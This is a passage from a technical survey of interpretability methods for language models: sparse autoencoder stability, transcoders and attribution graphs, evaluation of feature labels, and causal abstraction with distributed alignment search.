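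Delisle and Tan found that the features with the largest effect on the model's predictions were the least consistent across runs. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the predictions. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. The dominant direction was again responsible. A TopK SAE can rebuild it from many different sets of features that each point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel out. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and makes the predictions much worse, so the feature looks important even though it is an arbitrary product of that run. This is a problem for anyone who uses ablation to choose features for a circuit.

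A simple fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. When Delisle and Tan did this, the share of top-50 features that recurred in the affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of features were shared, so the fix makes the important features much more trustworthy but doesn't make the dictionary unique.

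Different language models also seem to share many features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes adapters that map the activations of several models into a common space, and a single SAE with 32,768 features trained on the result. On the same input, any two of the four models shared roughly 24 of their 32 active features. OLMo, which the SAE had not been trained on, overlapped with the others just as much. One feature responded to nationalities in all of them. The adapters are designed to make the models' activations comparable, so they probably account for some of this agreement. The result therefore doesn't show that separately trained SAEs would match this well.

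### Comparisons with simpler methods

In several tests in 2025, simpler methods were more useful than SAEs. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes trained directly on the activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from SAE features, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on a large collection of classification tasks and found that SAE features gave no consistent advantage, even when labelled examples were scarce or partly wrong. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. SAE features did worse on it than simple baselines, including asking for the change in the prompt. Google DeepMind has since given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

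Probes have an advantage in such tests because they learn from labelled examples of the concept, whereas the SAE must already have found it without labels. Losing to a probe therefore doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless. Two other studies tested more directly whether they might be, by checking whether the usual quality scores drop when there is little or nothing to find.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the feature's score measured how well the description predicted where it fired. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Words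 occur sparsely in text, and a random network may preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to find features for individual words.

One difference was that features in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few. The random-network control therefore doesn't reproduce features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to the bridge in Greek, Japanese and images. But it does undermine the use of average description scores as proof that SAEs have uncovered learned computation.

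In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the language model was trained normally and parts of the SAE were random instead. In one version the feature directions stayed fixed at random values, in another the encoder weights did, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on Gemma-2 2B:

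| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it looks, because every version could still learn a lot. In the third, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A vector that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Still, the scores evidently can't be used to distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one.

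Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which is consistent with the missing features for some London boroughs. The test may be harder for SAEs than a real model's activations, because about 20 features were active at once in only 100 dimensions, whereas the team's SAEs for Gemma-2 2B had 80 to 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions.

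### Finding unknown concepts and choosing which features to steer

In reply to the negative results, Peng and colleagues (2025) advise using SAEs "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". Training a probe for harmful requests requires someone to have thought of that concept and collected examples, while an SAE can find a concept that nobody had thought to look for. The 2025 comparisons mostly tested known concepts, so they provide little evidence about this use. The evidence for it is still mainly individual cases, and a feature found this way needs separate tests because dictionaries vary so much from run to run.

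Searching for unknown concepts with an SAE is difficult in practice because the SAE produces a separate list of features for every token. A long transcript can yield millions of activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. The June update therefore averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

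When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which features described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. They were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features, because averaging loses specific words. The turn-averaged SAE is therefore better for a first look at a long transcript, and the ordinary SAE is better for identifying a particular turn.

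Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied to the steering results in 2025, arguing that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right features. Selecting them is difficult, as the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates with two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. The texts that activate the two features most strongly look alike, with both firing on the word "green", and both features directly promote green-related words. Both are also active at the same token of a prompt that asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the model's answer from green to red, but suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature feeds into later features about hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the prompt asks for the hex value of green.

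The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group changed the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Adding the output words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355, which still leaves the problem mostly unsolved. The test is small, but the first score is barely better than chance, so the texts that activate a feature, the usual basis for naming it, give very little information about which of several similar features the model is using for its answer.

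## Tracing a computation from prompt to answer with attribution graphs

To find out which features a model uses for an answer, researchers need to know how features influence one another, which is hard to work out with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an SAE feature for Polish surnames before an MLP. Patching can show that this feature activates another one after the MLP, but only for the prompt tested. On other prompts, English surnames might activate the later feature too, or Polish ones might fail to. SAE features alone do not reveal how the MLP behaves in general, because the influence passes through its neurons, often thousands of them, and each applies a nonlinear function.

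### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

Their alternative, the transcoder, stands in for the MLP. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input x instead of reproducing its own input. If TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z lists the activities of its features, training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Let e be a feature's encoder vector and d its decoder vector. At a given token position, an earlier feature s contributes this much to the input of a later feature t:

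z_s · (d_s · e_t)

The first factor depends on the prompt. The second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it describes a connection that holds for every prompt. The same method shows which tokens activate a feature, without any example texts. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

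Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They also inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE. The two kinds of features therefore seem about equally interpretable.

### Building the graph for one prompt

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that extend this approach to all the MLPs of a model at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

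The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and has separate decoder vectors for the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what all features up to that layer send to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(k→ℓ) a_k, for all layers k up to ℓ

Here a_k holds the activities of the features that read from layer k. The cross-layer design shortens the graphs because models often amplify the same information over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer.

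Substituting the reconstructions for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Its errors can compound from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version of it for each prompt. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add back the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction as a fixed quantity called an error node. The local version then matches the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes correct whatever the reconstructions get wrong.

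Freezing makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. A head with fixed attention weights only multiplies and adds, and normalisation with a fixed factor only divides by a constant. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ (d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_(ℓ→t) e_t)

where a_s is the activity of s, d_(s,ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs over the layers from s to just before t. The matrix J describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the position of s to the position of t, through the residual stream and attention heads but not through any other MLP. One backward pass from t gives its incoming edges from all earlier features.

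The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 1.5 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.4 from a "state" feature, −0.3 from a feature for foreign cities and 0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 1.8, and it is active if its threshold is below that. The graph accounts for the whole 1.8, but nobody can interpret the 0.2 from the error node.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to one, and puts them in a matrix M. Squaring M gives the strength of two-step paths, cubing it gives that of three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

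B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output by this measure. At the default settings, it keeps about one in 10 nodes and about one in 500 edges, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features by hand and group those with similar roles on that prompt into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

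The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers then test it on the original model. They suppress or activate a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Suppressing a feature is almost bound to weaken the features it supports directly in the graph, because each edge is a calculation of that same linear effect. Changes further along the chain are therefore more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

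### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there by first identifying the state, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Besides features for Dallas itself, Lindsey and colleagues identified four main groups:

- "Capital" features respond to the word or the idea. Four fire most strongly on the exact word, while others respond to its equivalents in several languages.
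- "Texas" features respond to various Texan subjects, such as the state's laws and government, but not specifically to Dallas or Austin.
- "Say a capital" features promote the names of capitals or tend to fire just before one.
- "Say Austin" features promote the token "Austin". One of them fires on landmarks in central Texas.

The strongest paths look like this:

```
Dallas ---> Texas ------------+
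                              |
                              v
capital --> say a capital --> say Austin --> "Austin"
```

The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups also promote "Austin" directly. Dallas features have direct edges to Austin features too, so a memorised shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model continued with something other than a capital. The two paths seem to supply different information, one about the place and one about the kind of answer.

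In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate state, Texas, with California. They first ran the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though those that were not US states needed stronger activation, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

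This result reveals more than the patching in Chinchilla, which copied an answer that earlier layers had already worked out. Here the inserted features represented a state, and the model produced that state's capital. But some of the California features might promote "Sacramento" directly, as some Texas features promote "Austin", so the swap alone does not prove that the model looked up the capital in a separate step. The interventions were also unusually strong. To change an answer, the researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their original activity instead of setting them to zero.

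### Rhymes and translations

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the second line began. The team had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit". When the team activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, this kind of intervention changed the last word only when the team applied it at the newline.

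They call this planning, but found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other words or the model does not always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same mechanism in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. At the newline, he found no excess of features that anticipate the rhyme, and steering worked close to the rhyme word instead. He treats this as a limit on where the original result applies, not as a refutation. The models were much less capable than Haiku, and he had to search for features without attribution graphs because none were available for these transcoders.

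Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. When the team replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, although the new features needed about four times their normal activity. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer. English still has a special status, because the multilingual features often have stronger direct connections to English words.

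To see how general this is, the team compared which features were active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was largest in the middle layers, and larger in Haiku than in the 18-layer model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the overlap also grows with the length of the text. The last sentences of matching paragraphs overlapped more than the first ones, while unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the overlap grows because the model builds up a fuller shared representation as it processes the text, not just because longer texts activate more features by chance.

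### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for their largest transcoders:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Without error nodes to correct it, the 18-layer replacement model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The paper doesn't report this figure for Haiku, whose reconstructions are less accurate.

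Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced from the input tokens to the output. On a representative prompt from a patent document, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, so about two-fifths of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer scored almost as well on completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 on replacement.

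Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Haiku, and the researchers themselves judged what was satisfying. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they describe only a small fraction of what happens in the model. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, although validation can take longer. That is much faster than the months of work on Chinchilla, but each graph covers only one prompt. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds the graphs strikingly understandable but notes that labelling and grouping require manual labour.

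Researchers also have to train the transcoder once for each model. For the open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for two million features in the 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,844 hours for five million features in the 9-billion-parameter model.

### Attention and other missing parts

With attention frozen, a graph shows what information a head moved from a position but not why the head attended there. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph for this prompt in Haiku only links the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". Older methods could explain why the head attended to "Sally", so Ameisen and colleagues accept that the new method is worse in this respect.

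Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly answers "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that fire on the correct option. They showed by intervention that these features are crucial, but could only guess how attention uses them. The graph therefore misses the step that Lieberum and colleagues studied in Chinchilla.

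In principle, one can split up attention in a similar way. The query and the key are each approximately a sum of contributions from features, so their dot product is approximately a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. But with 235 active features per token, there can be up to about 55,000 pairs for each head and each pair of positions. Several heads may also jointly perform one function, in which case no single head's pairs would explain it.

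*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the low-dimensional signals that make attention heads attend where they do. Its method, ACC++, uses one forward pass per prompt and no replacement model. On a multilingual version of the indirect-object task, the signals passing through shared components differed between languages. This is a reason for caution about the multilingual result in Haiku, because components shared across languages may not carry the same representation.

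Attention can also do much of the computation itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Gurnee and colleagues later found that Haiku detects when a line of text is nearly full. Attention heads rotate a representation of the number of characters so far, relative to the line length. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports similar geometric representations of length and position in another model. The study began with the task of writing sentences of a given length, then found that the model uses the same countdown mechanism in many other tasks.

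Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain the answer. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to explain why those features are off. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. That worked because they already suspected what to compare, but there is no general way to pick out the relevant features from the transcoder's tens of millions of inactive ones.

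Unusual inputs can leave almost nothing to trace. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Long prompts are also difficult to trace because the graph grows with every token. The algorithm can save computation by starting at the output and expanding only the most influential nodes, but a person still has to interpret the resulting graph.

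A larger dictionary solves only part of this, because its features are more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Different prompts can therefore produce different graphs even if the model does the same thing in each. The transcoder's weights should in theory show connections that hold across prompts, but many of the largest weights have no effect because they link features that are never active together.

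### Whether the replacement computes the answer in the same way

A replacement model can reach the right output through different steps than the original model, and the cross-layer design makes this more likely. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter cross-layer graph misrepresents the computation.

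Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a broader set of features than those in the case studies. On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly less faithful by this measure. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for short steps than for long chains, where interventions on the original model are most needed.

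Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tries the method on a task for which researchers already had an explanation. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found neurons in GPT-2 small that handle the greater-than task by promoting years after the first date and suppressing earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. The resulting replacement model matched the original's top token 59% of the time. The graph contained clearly relevant features, and finding them did not take the elaborate experiments used in the earlier study.

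The mechanism looked less tidy, however. The feature that most strongly promoted "18" favours large numbers almost regardless of the first year, and promotes "62" even after "1790". Another contributes only when the first year is 1711, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, among the more influential, promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire suggests that this may be partly because the features were chosen using a single prompt, while the earlier study averaged over many. A sparse dictionary may also break a general comparison into many special cases. The experiment did not include interventions on the model to test the features, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

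### Tools for other models

Outside researchers can now build such graphs for open models. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source Python library, computes them from existing transcoders, displays them in Anthropic's interface and lets users change features to test the result. For the Gemma 3 models, researchers can use the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, which saves much of the initial work. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) extends circuit tracing to linear probes.

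*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface for an OLMo model that also automates the labelling. It gives a language model the tokens that activate each feature most strongly, and the model writes a short description, such as "identifying JSON syntax". This saves the most tedious part of the work, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Their own labels were sometimes wrong too. Working only from example texts, they labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the error only because they could check every possible input for arithmetic.

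## How a component's meaning is assigned and tested

A label such as "sum ending in 5" is a hypothesis about what a component represents, and for most components researchers can check it only on a sample of text. The usual tests measure how well the label predicts when the component is active. Other tests measure whether changing the component alters the model's behaviour as the label implies. A wrong label can do well on either kind of test.

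### Writing and scoring a description

To label a component, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the excerpts that activate the component most strongly. A person or a language model then describes what the excerpts have in common. OpenAI researchers automated this in 2023 by having GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues extended the approach to SAE features with an open-source tool called Delphi (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes these two systems as dominant in current practice.

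There are several ways to score a label:

- Simulation: a language model reads the label and predicts the component's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.
- Detection: a language model reads the label and decides which excerpts in a mixed set activate the component.
- Fuzzing: this works like detection, but some tokens are marked and the language model judges whether they fit the label.
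- Newly written inputs: a language model writes texts that fit the label, and researchers measure how strongly the component responds to them.
- Intervention: researchers change the component's activation while the model writes, and measure how much more probable the label seems to another model that reads the result.

Scoring labels gets expensive when a dictionary has millions of features. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features, with 100 excerpts each, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $588 for detection and $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the cheaper methods, fuzzing and detection, matched human judgement about as well as simulation did.

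Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. *ADAG* (2026), a system for labelling attribution graphs, uses separate prompts to describe what activates a neuron and which continuations it promotes.

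### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Consider an invented feature that responds to things being ended or cancelled, most strongly in contracts. Someone who reads only its strongest excerpts might label it "ending a legal contract". The table compares this narrow label with a broader one, "something ended or called off", by how many excerpts a language model accepts as matching each:

| Activation | Typical excerpt | Excerpts | Narrow label | Broad label |
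|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | "either party may terminate this agreement" | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 to 8 | "she was dismissed without notice" | 30 | 9 | 25 |
| Above 0 but below 4 | "they called off the picnic" | 60 | 3 | 45 |
| 0 | "the river is wide here" | 100 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the test uses the ten strongest excerpts and ten inactive ones, and the broad label wrongly matches one of the inactive ones. The narrow label scores 95% and the broad one 90%. On all 200 excerpts, the broad label scores 85.5% and the narrow one only 60.5%, because the narrow label misses most of the weaker cases. The easier test therefore ranks the narrow label higher, even though it is less accurate on the full set.

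Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern in real features. Labels based only on the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly were better for ruling out texts where it was inactive, but they missed many weak activations. Sampling excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths helped, though it sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful.

The choice of dataset can change a component's label completely. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single entries of the vector that BERT, an early Google language model, computes for a sentence. They call these entries neurons. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In novels, it responded most to sentences about characters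 taking things out of pockets and cases. Across four datasets, the neurons the team examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

In a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two annotators looked at sets of sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together in this space, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets.

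### Current scores and what they measure

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable the scores are for SAE features in Pythia-160M and the eight-billion-parameter Apertus. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections. Average detection scores, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.66 to 0.69.

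The scores of individual features were much less stable than these averages. Reliability here is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features. Drawing new examples from the same text collection gave reliabilities of about zero for simulation in both models, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. Rewording the labels changed the scores far less, with reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.93 for these two scores. The method can therefore give a steady average for a dictionary while revealing little about which of its features have good labels. Choices such as the text collection and the examples also affected scores more than the SAE's design did.

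Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different problem in fuzzing results for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site that stores features and their labels. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active excerpts and 3.6 in inactive ones. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in inactive excerpts, scored 0.969 without the labels, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. The models did not appear to exploit the count, but their score is weak evidence for the labels because a rule that ignores the labels can beat it.

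Chen also ran a simulation test on ordinary stretches of text without these cues. Across 49 features, the correlation was 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The labels therefore help predict activation but leave much of its variation unexplained. Chen does not show that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong, but recommends reporting each score beside the best score possible without the label.

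### Matching a network to an algorithm

A label can predict a component's activity perfectly even if the model never uses the component. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard by matching parts of the network to the variables of an algorithm. If the match is right, swapping a variable's value in the algorithm and swapping the corresponding activation in the network should produce the same result.

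An algorithm for indirect-object identification might have one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second name is repeated, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". In "Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", the first name is repeated. Copying the variable's value from the Anna sentence into the run on the Mary sentence makes the algorithm output "John". If the network implements this algorithm, the corresponding patch should make it output "John" too, not "Mary" or "Tom".

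In general, let b be the base input, s the source input, V a variable of the algorithm A, and Z the part of the network N matched to V. The condition is

N(b, with Z set to its value on s) = A(b, with V set to its value on s)

In the form that researchers usually test, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate part of the network, and if the two give the same output after any matching swap. A swap replaces the values of one or more variables, and of the corresponding parts of the network, with their values from other inputs. The outputs must agree for all inputs, including when several variables are swapped at once. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps for which the two outputs agree.

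A variable rarely corresponds to a few whole neurons, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns a rotation R of the activation space and assigns the first k rotated coordinates to the variable. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the two inputs, the patched activation is

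h' = Rᵀ · [first k entries of R·h_s, remaining entries of R·h_b]

The experimenter runs the rest of the network on h' and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable, keeping the network's weights fixed. The remaining coordinates hold everything the algorithm ignores.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found perfect matches in small networks on two tasks. The first is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as each pair containing identical objects, and the second is to judge whether one word entails another. But on the entailment task, they could break the subspace that seemed to represent the relation down into representations of the individual words. A perfect match therefore doesn't establish that the chosen variable is the most basic description.

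*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, using a version of the method that also learns the size of the subspace. The task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and accuracy was around 85% even on unfamiliar prompts. The method can therefore find simple variables in fairly large models, but someone has to propose the algorithm first.

### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

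A successful swap does not prove that the model normally uses the subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden activations to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch uses variation in the first unit to activate the second, while the third keeps its old value.

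Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the names inside the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the indirect-object circuit. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 47%, although patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream instead reversed the model's preference on average and changed its answer on 75% of prompts. Further experiments supported the view that this direction represents the position.

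Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the MLP patch changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several components often contribute to one answer. Three shifts of that size would be enough to change the answer.

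Wu and colleagues also object that the third unit in the toy network would fail the test used to detect the illusion. Removing the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero leaves only 20% of the effect. That figure holds only if the remaining vector is not rescaled. Rescaling it to length one, as subspace patching requires, restores the full effect, but this is also true of the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction there is artificial, because rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles. The distinction is less arbitrary in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

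Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a more general check, comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the entire state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, patching the whole state raises the output by 4. The misleading direction also contributes +4, but the perpendicular direction in the same plane contributes −4, so the two cancel unless only one is patched. The third unit contributes the remaining +4.

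Training can favour such directions because DAS usually rewards a larger effect. On a task about film reviews, the learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B's final state moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. In fourteen models of up to 32 billion parameters, training the direction to match the whole-state effect removed most of this excess. Compared with whole-state patching, the MLP direction in GPT-2 is clearly suspect. Even the better direction in the residual stream has a slightly larger effect than whole-state patching, with a reduction of 141% compared with 124%.

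### Why the mapping needs a restriction

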